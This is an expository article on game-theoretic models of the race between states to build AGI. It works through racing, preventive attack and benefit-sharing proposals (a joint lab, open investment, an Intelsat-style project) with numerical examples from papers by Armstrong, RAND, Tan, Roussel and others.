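# Benefit sharing and the incentive to race or attack: game-theoretic models

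## The choice between joining, racing and striking

Game-theoretic models of the AI race are simplified mathematical accounts of how states behave when each wants to build very powerful AI before its rivals do. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of the literature concerns *artificial general intelligence* (AGI). Definitions vary, but the term roughly means AI that can do most of the economic and military work that now takes human thought. The simplest models have two states, a leader in AI development and a laggard. Most authors have the United States and China in mind.

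Each state can build a joint AI project with its rival, race alone, or attack the rival's project. In a joint project, each state holds an agreed claim on the gains. A state compares what it expects from each option, so promising it a share of the gains makes joining more attractive. Researchers use the models to work out how large that share must be, and when no share would be large enough.

### Why a laggard might race or strike

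If the winner takes nearly everything, even a state with poor odds has a reason to race. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe but reject the argument that the first nation to build smarter-than-human systems will dominate the global order, possibly permanently. On this view, the loser faces subjection at best and destruction at worst. A lagging state that stops on its own gives up its chance of winning and gains no protection, because the leader continues.

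The same fear can lead a state to launch a preventive attack, striking now because it expects to be weaker later. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five papers on the security dangers of the race, Karl Mueller regards preventive attack as the path to war most relevant to the race, and thinks it especially likely when a competitor seems about to win. The targets could be data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models themselves or the people who build them, and an attacker could use anything from missiles to sabotage too subtle for the victim to trace. According to *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, states will probably recognise the moment when AI becomes decisive only in hindsight, which gives a worried state a reason to act early. Advocates of mutual sabotage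 would turn this incentive into a doctrine under which each power threatens to disable any rival project that nears dominance.

James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that AGI will neither let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in one blow nor give it a perfect defence, so even an enormous lead would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed peer. If he is right, the loser of the race keeps its independence and has much less to fear. Mueller himself allows that China might be content to let the Americans develop AGI first, obtain the results by espionage, and put them to better use. A state with that plan has no interest in wrecking American laboratories. But Mueller also stresses that leaders act on their beliefs about AGI, whether or not those beliefs prove correct, so the payoffs in a model of the race are best read as what leaders expect.

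Mueller sorts the ways a leader might avert an attack into protection, threats and rewards. Protection costs money up front and may leave gaps for the attacker to choose from. Threats of retaliation are much less effective against an attacker who expects to stay hidden. Rewards, such as an agreement to share technology, make peace more attractive than attacking, so they still work when the attacker could not be traced. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to racing. They argue that a credible promise of benefits makes losing less harmful, so a state may gain more by cutting back its own programme than by taking its chances in the race. A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) yields an optimal percentage of the prize to share, at which the race is no longer winner-takes-all.

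### Three proposals

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, April 2025) proposes merging two of the most successful laboratories, such as OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, and putting both governments' AI investment behind the result. The paper argues that disarmament, the remedy from the nuclear age, suits AI badly. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on something better, but one that gives up AI also forgoes new medicines and a great deal of wealth. Sharing models could bring the laggard level with the leader at once, because a trained model is computer code that can be copied at almost no cost. But a promise to share is not credible on its own, since either side could secretly build a better model and pass on the inferior one. With a joint laboratory, each country knows it is at the frontier as long as that laboratory is the best in the world.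 If either government comes to suspect that the other has something better elsewhere, the fear of falling behind returns.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies, most likely American, develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares on the stock market to buyers everywhere, including the governments of strategic rivals. He prefers this to a new international body because property law is long established and because the present arrangement is already fairly close, since anyone with access to the markets can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta. A host government might seize a company that had grown rich enough, so he lists safeguards ranging from treaties to remote switches that would let a group of foreign countries shut down the company's data centres. He also concedes that shareholding would not at present persuade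 America's rivals to abandon their own projects, since Washington could still refuse to sell them the best systems, though it might reduce the urgency or scale of those projects at the margin.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note that its author describes as work in progress, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. Nine countries would found the project, with the United States holding 52% of the equity and votes and the other eight sharing 15%. China would not be a founder, because the author presumes that Washington would refuse, but it could join later. A country outside the project would count as "in good standing" and receive benefits if it stopped training frontier models, but would lose all AI-related trade if it continued. The plan would therefore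 raise a laggard's payoff from holding back and lower its payoff from racing.

### What a state can share

Dennis and colleagues divide benefit sharing into the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. The three proposals add control rights, meaning votes, vetoes and physical ways to stop the project. The table shows what a rival state would get under each proposal. The equal division of profits and governance in the first column comes from Goldstein and Salib's earlier essay on DeepSeek.

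| | Goldstein and Salib | Bostrom | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money or equity | An equal share of profits, through taxes | Shares at the market price, perhaps up to 20% for any one country | Part of a 10% reserve for all countries in good standing; a further 23% is for sale |
| Model access | Its own version of the common base model | No guarantee | Cheap, restricted online access |
| Computing power | Roughly half the computing power for running models | Possibly some data centres on its soil | The right to buy frontier chips, for members |
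| Control rights | Equal governance | Votes that vary with the class of share | Votes in proportion to equity, for member countries |

These benefits are poor substitutes for one another. Money is the most flexible, but Clare, Manning and Dennis remark in a summary of the same study that it may do little for a country that wants a part in AI development. A dividend also does not protect a country from a rival's army. Access to a model helps only a state that has the machines to run it. Goldstein and Salib point out that a country with 10,000 times less computing power would in effect have 10,000 times fewer copies. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing technology can narrow the gap between the two states, improve the laggard's chance of winning, and so draw it into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

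Control rights matter because they help secure the other benefits of joining, and they can be divided differently from profits. Bostrom's illustrative company has share classes with one, ten and a thousand votes per share, all of which receive profits. Under Forethought's plan, the American majority decides ordinary questions, but the most important ones, such as when to deploy a model, require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

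A formal model usually represents what a joining state receives as a single number, the joining share z, which is the fraction of the joint project's gains that go to that state. This makes the calculations possible, but it treats 30% of the money and 30% of the computing power as equivalent, although a defence ministry would value them differently.

### The basic concepts

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) presents a simple model that illustrates the main concepts. The *players* are the decision-makers, here two countries. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player, such as 1 for winning the race and 0 for losing it. *Expected utility* is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities, so a 30% chance of winning and a 70% chance of losing gives an expected utility of 0.3.

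Each of two countries chooses between a careful programme and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI receives A and the other receives B. The countries are equally likely to win if they make the same choice, but if only one accelerates, the careful one wins with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added risk of disaster. The table uses illustrative values to show one country's expected payoff when A is 1, B is 0 and x is 0.3, with a small and a large c.

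| | c = 0.1 | c = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It alone accelerates | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Its rival alone accelerates | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Both accelerate | 0.4 | 0.2 |

With the small cost, accelerating is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the other player does. It yields 0.6 rather than 0.5 if the rival is careful, and 0.4 rather than 0.2 if the rival accelerates. Both players therefore accelerate and get 0.4 each, although each would have got 0.5 if both had been careful. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, named after two suspects who each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but who both end up worse off than if both had kept silent.

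With the large cost, a country whose rival is careful does better to be careful too. Mutual care is then a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own, just as no driver gains by switching to the right while everybody else keeps left. Mutual acceleration is also an equilibrium, because once the rival has accelerated, the risk is there anyway and a country that holds back only loses the race. A game in which the players must settle on the same one of several equilibria is a *coordination game*. Mutual care stops being an equilibrium when the expected gain from accelerating alone, (0.5 − x)(A − B), exceeds c. A payment that raises B at the winner's expense narrows the gap between A and B, which weakens the incentive to accelerate.

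Writers disagree about which of the two games describes the real race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the popular argument that "if we don't build it, then they will". In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify racing are reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival, they argue, then a race risks war and the loss of control over the AI, and each side should prefer restraint provided that it can trust the other to show it. They call this a trust dilemma. In Abraham and colleagues' terms, they claim that c is large. This is an empirical claim that game theory cannot settle, and even if it is true, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too.

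### A running example

Abraham and colleagues model the two countries as identical and unable to enter a joint project or attack each other. A slightly different example adds a leader, a laggard and the offer of a share of the benefits. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Let the prize be worth 1, with nothing for the loser. In a race the laggard wins with probability 0.3 and the leader with probability 0.7, provided that the race does not end in catastrophe, which has probability 0.2 and leaves both with nothing. Racing costs each state 0.02. The joint project can afford more caution, and its probability of catastrophe is 0.1. But it may start late or collapse, so both states apply a *delivery factor* of 0.8, the fraction of a promised share's value that they count on after allowing for delay and for the risk of never receiving it. Utility is linear, which means that each extra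 unit of resources is worth the same as the one before. The expected utilities are then:

- Racing, for the laggard: 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.02 = 0.22
- Racing, for the leader: 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.02 = 0.54
- A share z of the joint project, for either: 0.9 × 0.8 × z = 0.72z

A state's *outside option* is the payoff it expects if it refuses the deal and either races or strikes, whichever is better. This example assumes for now that racing is better; if a strike were worth more than 0.22 to the laggard, the laggard would demand a larger share. The laggard joins only if 0.72z is at least 0.22, which requires a share of about 31%. By the same calculation, the leader requires 75%. These shares add up to 106% of the project, so the *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that every party prefers to its outside option, is empty and no deal is possible.

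The race is worth 0.76 to the two states together, and the joint project only 0.72. Cooperation adds 0.10 by reducing the risk of catastrophe and 0.04 by avoiding racing costs, but doubts about delivery subtract 0.18. A more generous offer to the laggard cannot close this gap, because whatever the laggard gains comes out of the leader's share. The two states are not in a prisoner's dilemma, because no division of the joint project would leave both better off than the race does.

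Changing the odds of victory leaves the total untouched:

| Laggard's chance of winning | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.3% | 97.2% | 105.6% |
| 0.3 | 30.6% | 75.0% | 105.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.8% | 52.8% | 105.6% |

With linear utility, then, the odds settle how the states would divide the project, and only the total surplus, the joint project's value minus that of the race, decides whether any division is acceptable. Suppose that both states trusted the project completely, with a delivery factor of 1. It would be worth 0.90, the laggard would need 24% and the leader 60%, and any share for the laggard between 24% and 40% would suit both. (Even then the deal could fail if one of them would later have reason to break it, which is the commitment problem.)

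The equal split in Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory falls outside that range. A leader with a 70% chance of winning would reject it even if it trusted the project completely. Forethought's free reserve gives all countries in good standing 10% of the equity between them, which is far less than this laggard asks. However, the threat to cut off trade would also make racing worth less to the laggard. The comparison is rough because equity in a project is not the same as a fraction of all its gains.

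Goldstein and Salib also argue that rivals should race less the closer they are to each other. Their example is a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the start, may sensibly run, but two runners who start level should agree to cancel. The last row of the table does not support this claim, because at even odds the two states are exactly as far from a deal as before. The footrace is persuasive because nobody values $50 million as much as they fear being shot. Goldstein and Salib do assume that states are averse to risk, but the table uses linear utility, which leaves that aversion out.

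## What a state can expect from racing

The running example fixes the laggard's chance of winning at 30% and the risk of catastrophe at 20%. In a real race, both numbers would depend on how careful the states were. A model of racing therefore needs one rule for who wins and another for how much the risk rises when states are less careful.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later authors build on this model. Each team has a randomly assigned *capability* between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's *score* is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.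 For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. A weaker team with capability 0.7 can win by cutting its safety to 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.4 but raises the risk of disaster from 40% to 70%.

The maximum, μ, represents how much skill matters relative to risk-taking. Precautions can lower a score by at most 1, so cutting corners seldom changes the winner when μ is 10 but easily can when μ is 0.5.

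A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival builds a working AI. Armstrong and his co-authors call e *enmity*, and it measures how much worse losing is than winning. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state that expects to be subjugated if it loses has high enmity even if it does not hate its rival. In the running example enmity is 1, because a state gets nothing if it loses and nothing if there is a disaster.

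How careful the teams are depends on what they know. In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times e, since the difference matters only if the AI works. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), and the teams choose that level or 1, whichever is smaller. Two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity, e, falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety.

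If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams are more careful. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. The winner is therefore reckless only if it is weak, which can happen only if all the teams are weak.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and on the enmity between teams, e. To overtake, the second team must set its safety Δ below the leader's, and winning is then worth that lower safety level. Conceding is worth the leader's safety level times 1 − e. The two are equal when the leader's safety level is Δ/e, and if the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by overtaking. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%.

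The formulas give these risks of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk in their model is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Whether public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge depends on the other parameters. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, for example, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public. Armstrong and colleagues do not conclude that states should simply keep secrets, because secrecy can also destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

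More teams usually mean more danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, the risk is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because it is unlikely that all five are weak. "Racing to the Precipice" describes mergers as the most useful way to reduce the number of teams, and lists joint projects and shared technology among the ways to reduce enmity.

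Two limits of the model matter for states. No team can decline to build, and a disaster is never worse than the worst defeat.

### Near and distant prizes

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race over many rounds. In each round the teams divide a modest benefit, and the first to finish every round takes a large prize. Safe work costs money. Unsafe work is faster by a factor v, but it carries a probability r of a setback that wipes out the team's gains, and a team caught cutting corners loses that round's benefit. Each team either always works safely, never does, or starts safely and then copies its rival's last move. The paper simulates a population of 100 players who tend to imitate whoever is doing better, instead of working out what a perfectly rational team would do.

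If the prize is near, it is worth far more than what a team can earn along the way, and speed determines who wins it. Two safe teams each get half the prize on average. Two unsafe teams do too, but they get it v times sooner, and each loses its gains with probability r. Everyone is therefore better off if all teams are safe when r exceeds 1 − 1/v, which is 33% if unsafe work is one and a half times as fast. But when teams imitate more successful rivals, safety is favoured only if r exceeds 1 − 1/(3v), or 78%. The 3 appears because an unsafe team takes the whole prize from a safe rival and half of it from an unsafe one, while a safe team gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Between 33% and 78%, the population drifts into unsafe work although everyone would gain from safety. Below 33%, unsafe work is better for everyone, and a rule against it would do harm.

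If the prize is distant, the benefits of each round outweigh it, and the chance of being caught matters instead of speed. Careful teams then tend to prevail, sometimes even when all teams would gain more by rushing. With a benefit of 4 and a safety cost of 1 in each round, and a 10% chance of detection, teams gain more if they all rush than if they all take precautions, as long as the risk of a setback is below about 50%. Han and colleagues therefore want to encourage risk-taking in part of this regime, the reverse of their advice for a near prize. Copying a rival's last move helps restrain unsafe teams only when the prize is distant, because when it is near, the copier has usually lost before it can retaliate.

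Adding teams widens the range of conditions in which a team's own interest conflicts with the common interest, whether the prize is near or distant. When the prize is near and there are many teams, safe work no longer prevails without intervention, whatever the level of risk. If all the teams share a setback, the near-prize results stay the same, but unsafe work becomes more attractive when the prize is distant.

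The belief that superintelligence is close and that its first owner will dominate the world corresponds to the near-prize case. However, the method assumes that teams learn by imitation, so it suits many companies better than two governments, which will race only once and cannot learn this way. In the model, the worst outcome for a team is to end with nothing.

### When catastrophe is worse than losing

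A state may well fear extinction more than defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for this in a game between two states that either race or pause. If both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ is technological uncertainty. This *logistic function* is an S-shaped curve that starts at 50% when the states are level and approaches 100% as the lead grows. With σ = 0.1, a lead of 0.085 gives the 70% of the running example. With σ = 0.2, the same lead gives only 60%, because luck counts for more.

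A state that pauses is completely safe, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85. If the racing state wins, there is therefore a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a paused rival gives a state an extra 0.15 of capability, which raises its chance of beating an equal from 50% to 82% when σ is 0.1. The payoff is 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss, and −C for both states in a catastrophe. The *winner's advantage* W plays the same role as enmity, but C is new and makes a catastrophe worse than any defeat.

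Take two equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, and suppose that one of them expects the other to pause.

- If it pauses too, it wins safely half the time: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- If it races: 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) = 0.695 − 0.123C

Pausing is at least as good as racing if C is 1.59 or more, meaning that a catastrophe must seem at least 1.59 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. If W is 0.7, the loser keeps 0.3, which raises the value of pausing more than that of racing, and the threshold falls to 0.81. If W is 1 and σ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.76 because a sprint improves the odds less. These results use unrounded odds.

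If the state expects its rival to race, pausing is much less attractive, and C must be at least 8.86. For values between 1.59 and 8.86, each state therefore does best to copy the other, and both mutual racing and mutual pausing are stable. Roussel and colleagues name four strategic worlds by their stable outcomes. In *Preemption* both states race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. In *Trust* either of those outcomes can last, and in *Subversion* the leader pauses while the laggard races. Their formulas place the worlds at the following values of C, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

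| Leader's chance of winning | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | never | above 8.86 |
| 70% | below 2.63 | 2.63 to 4.92 | never | above 4.92 |
| 90% | below 0.97 | never | 0.97 to 3.66 | above 3.66 |

The laggard is harder to restrain because it will probably lose if both states pause, so it has more to gain from a gamble. As it falls further behind, the value of C at which it will answer a pause with a pause rises from 1.59 to 2.63 and then to 3.66. This gives some support to Goldstein and Salib's view that level rivals should find it easier to stop. But level rivals can also stay trapped in a mutual race at higher values of C than unequal rivals can, because neither is strong enough to pause alone, so they need more trust in each other to stop.

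The word "pause" is too strong, because in the calculation above a state that pauses against a paused rival still has a 50% chance of winning. Both states are still building AI, but carefully. The authors intend σ to allow for the possibility that superintelligence cannot be built, but it does not, because one of the two states always wins.

The paper also doesn't estimate C. It cites open letters, opinion polls and the founding of state AI safety institutes since 2023 as evidence that governments take the danger more seriously than before. These are evidence of worry, but they don't show how many times worse than defeat governments think a catastrophe would be. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

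### Does a shared catastrophe deter anyone?

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In his game either of two states can deploy an AGI worth V, at a cost of I. It works with probability π. If it fails, both states lose D. When the winner takes everything, the two states can expect:

- The state that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
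- The state that waits: −(1 − π)D

The advantage of going first is the difference between the two states' expected payoffs, πV − I, which does not depend on D. If V = 1, π = 0.8, I = 0.1 and D = 5, the first state expects −0.3 and the other expects −1. If D rises to 50, they expect −9.3 and −10, so going first is still better by 0.7.

Tan uses the term *suicide region* for the conditions under which states deploy even though they expect a net loss. In this example, a state prefers going first to being second once V exceeds 0.125, whatever the value of D. But it expects a net gain from deploying only if V exceeds 0.375 when D is 1, or 1.375 when D is 5. Greater danger therefore enlarges the suicide region without deterring any state from deploying.

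The subtraction is correct, but it assumes that the waiting state has the same expected loss, (1 − π)D, as the state that deploys. That is true only if the rival will deploy as soon as this state holds back, and will be exactly as careful. If the rival cannot deploy, waiting is worth 0 and deploying is worth −0.3 when D is 5, so the state waits. Tan accepts this, and expects caution to return if inspectors can confirm that a rival is far from ready, although a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system.

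D also matters again when levels of care differ. If D is 5 and the state thinks its rival's AI would work with probability 0.7 rather than 0.8, going first is worth an extra 0.5, which Tan calls the *saviour premium*. States that trust themselves more than their rivals therefore hurry more as D grows. Tan does not pursue the opposite case, in which a state trusts its rival more than itself. A state that puts its rival's probability of success at 0.9 prefers to let the rival go first once D exceeds 7.

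Roussel and colleagues' game contains a weaker form of the same effect. When the rival races, a state that pauses lowers the total risk of catastrophe only from 15% to 12.3%, because it will probably lose and the reckless rival will build the AI anyway. The cost of catastrophe, C, therefore almost cancels out when the state compares racing with pausing, which is why C must reach 8.86. If a paused state had no chance of winning, C would cancel out completely, as it does in Tan's game. When the rival pauses, a state that also pauses lowers the risk from 12.3% to zero, so C counts in full.

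The two papers therefore disagree about what would follow a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan predicts that it would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Roussel and colleagues' model, an accident could move the states from Preemption to Trust, where a pause can last, if it made them expect more harm from losing control.

### What each state expects of its rival

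Katzke and Futerman illustrate their trust dilemma with a table of payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The table lists the column player's payoff first. Read in the usual order, with the row player's first, it would make restraint the better choice in every case.) If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a state should hold back when p is at least 1/9. They conclude that inspection could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

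That low figure comes from illustrative payoffs. In Roussel and colleagues' game, with equal states, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state needs 79% confidence before it pauses when C is 2, 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5. The worse a catastrophe seems, the less reliable the inspectors need to be.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a state would race. The United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which the US government considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned with survival would then build, because 10% is less than 20%. This assumes that the 20% is fixed. If China would stop once it was sure that the United States had stopped, the chance might fall below 10% and the decision would change.

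The two sides make different assumptions about whether a rival's decision to race depends on what it expects. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred", and contrasts his game with that of Abraham and colleagues, whose players choose before the race begins. Katzke and Futerman, like Roussel and colleagues, let the rival's choice depend on its expectations. Each side may be right about a different stage. Tan's assumption is reasonable if two states are ready to deploy and neither can see what the other is doing. It is much less reasonable years earlier, when a large project would still be visible and unfinished, so an agreement has a better chance if the states make it early.

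*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* applies the same logic to a halt, in which nobody builds anything and both states get 0. A state whose rival has stopped should stop too if the probability of doom times the loss from doom exceeds the probability of success times the gain from winning. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below a 10% probability of doom and a coordination game above it. The essay responds to the commentator Hunter Ash, who holds that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50%, which would be true only if doom were no worse than winning is good.

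Ash's main fear is that a rival might build in secret and win outright. The cost of losing affects how sure a state must be that its rival has stopped, but it does not affect the crossover, since a state whose rival has really stopped cannot lose. At the 15% risk that Roussel and colleagues assume, doom must be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good under the essay's rule. A true halt is harder to sustain than careful development, because a state that halts gives up the chance of a safe victory.

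All these games treat a state as a single decision-maker. A 2023 Time article that compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice rather than an arms race pointed out that investors and researchers may care much more than the public about who wins. A government that listens mainly to its AI companies may therefore act on a higher W than its citizens would choose.

### A cost of catastrophe in the running example

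So far the running example has set C, the loss to each state from a catastrophe, to 0. If C is instead positive, measured in units of the prize, racing is worth 0.22 − 0.2C to the laggard and 0.54 − 0.2C to the leader, and a share z of the joint project is worth 0.72z − 0.1C. C does not cancel when a state compares the two options, because joining changes what both states do and halves the risk of catastrophe.

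| Cost of catastrophe to each state | Laggard needs | Leader needs | Together (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6% | 75.0% | 105.6% |
| 0.2 | 27.8% | 72.2% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 61.1% | 77.8% |

A deal is possible if a catastrophe is even a fifth (0.2) as bad as victory is good. If it is fully as bad, the laggard will join for a share of about 17% rather than 31%. The 0.2 figure is far below Roussel and colleagues' 1.59 because it assumes that both states keep to the agreement, in which case each does at least as well in the joint project as in the race. The threshold of 1.59 is for a state that could still race while its rival held back.

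## Adding a share for the loser of the race

In the running example, the loser of the race gets nothing, so each state has the strongest possible reason to win. Suppose instead that the winner must give the loser a fraction s of its gains, called the *loser's share*. This lowers the winner's payoff and raises the loser's, so each state has less reason to cut corners to get ahead.

### The share at which restraint becomes possible

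The game that Abraham and colleagues designed at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, gives a simple way to calculate how large the share must be. In it, accelerating is the dominant strategy when (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, where A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, x is a careful state's chance of beating an accelerating rival, and c is each state's loss from the added danger. The left-hand side is what a state gains from better odds of coming first.

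If the winner and loser split a prize of 1, with a share s going to the loser, then A = 1 − s and B = s. The gap A − B becomes 1 − 2s, because raising the loser's share lowers the winner's by the same amount. With x = 0.3 and c = 0.1, acceleration is dominant when 0.2(1 − 2s) > 0.1, which means s is below 25%. Above 25%, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which mutual care can last. The table gives one state's expected payoff.

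| | No share | Share of 25% | Share of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It alone accelerates | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Its rival alone accelerates | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Both accelerate | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In general, the threshold is a share of ½ × (1 − c/(0.5 − x)), or zero if that is negative. It rises when speed matters more (a lower x) and falls when acceleration is more dangerous:

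| | x = 0.1 | x = 0.3 | x = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.05 | 44% | 38% | 25% |
| c = 0.1 | 38% | 25% | 0% |
| c = 0.2 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan's game of two states that are ready to deploy, greater danger raises the share needed rather than lowering it. Tan also proposes that the winner share the prize, in order to close the suicide region, where states deploy although they expect a loss. If the second state receives a fraction S of the prize, the advantage of going first falls from πV − I to π(1 − 2S)V − I. In the earlier example, with an 80% chance of success and a deployment cost of 0.1, the region closes at a share of 40% if the shared loss from failure, D, is 1. The required share rises to 48% if D is 5, and approaches 50% as D grows. In the RAND game, two careful states avoid the danger, so greater danger reduces the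 share needed. In Tan's game, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's failure, so the share has to remove almost all of the advantage of going first.

### Why the race may continue

Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium even when the loser's share is above the threshold, as long as it is below one half. In the last column of the first table, a state whose rival accelerates gets 0.40 by accelerating too and 0.36 by being careful. The difference is 0.2(1 − 2s), which is positive for any such share, however large c is. A state that expects its rival to accelerate will therefore still race.

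A larger share reduces the trust a state needs. If p is the probability that the rival is careful, a state should be careful when p is at least (0.5 − x)(1 − 2s)/c. With the same x and c as before, a state would have to be certain that its rival is careful at a share of 25%, 80% confident at 30%, 40% confident at 40%, and 20% confident at 45%. Two governments that know little about each other's laboratories would therefore need to share much more than the 25% threshold.

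If the loser's share is above one half, the loser gets more than the winner, and caution becomes the dominant strategy. (The appendix to the RAND study adds the condition that caution must also improve the odds of coming first, but under the study's own formulas the result holds without it.) But each state would then prefer the other to build AGI. The game assumes that one of them always does, so it doesn't address whether either would choose to.

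Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, also find that both racing and restraint can be equilibria, in a much richer model. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. If the risk is intermediate, the firms may either race or pace themselves, with the leader waiting for safety research to catch up. If the risk is high, only pacing is an equilibrium. In the RAND game, no level of danger rules out a race, because a careful state cannot undo the danger that its rival creates. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, because the risk depends only on the more advanced firm. Fudenberg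 and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, although the players in their model care only about profit.

### Transfers and spillovers

So far, whatever the loser received has come out of the winner's payoff, which makes it a *transfer*. A *spillover* benefits the loser without reducing the winner's payoff, as when a medicine that one country's AI discovers also cures people in the other. Many models of the race treat every benefit to the loser as a spillover. Armstrong and his co-authors give the winner 1 and the loser 1 − e, where e is enmity, so lower enmity raises only the loser's payoff. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller winner's advantage also raises only the loser's payoff.

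A spillover must be larger than a transfer to have the same effect. In the RAND game, a spillover of b sets A at 1 and B at b, which closes the gap by b, whereas a transfer of b would close it by 2b. With x = 0.3 and c = 0.1, restraint becomes possible at a spillover of 50% or a transfer of 25%.

Rescaling the payoffs converts a transfer into an equivalent level of enmity. After a 25% transfer, the winner has 0.75 and the loser 0.25. Dividing both by 0.75 gives the winner 1 and the loser 0.33, and it doesn't change the teams' decisions because a disaster is still worth 0. Enmity is 1 minus the loser's rescaled payoff, or 0.67. For a transfer of share s, enmity is e = (1 − 2s)/(1 − s). The next table shows how this affects the risk of disaster in the Armstrong model with two teams, public capabilities and μ = 1.

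| Loser receives | Enmity, transfer | Risk, transfer | Enmity, spillover | Risk, spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 67% | 1 | 67% |
| 10% | 0.89 | 63% | 0.90 | 63% |
| 25% | 0.67 | 52% | 0.75 | 56% |
| 40% | 0.33 | 30% | 0.60 | 48% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 42% |

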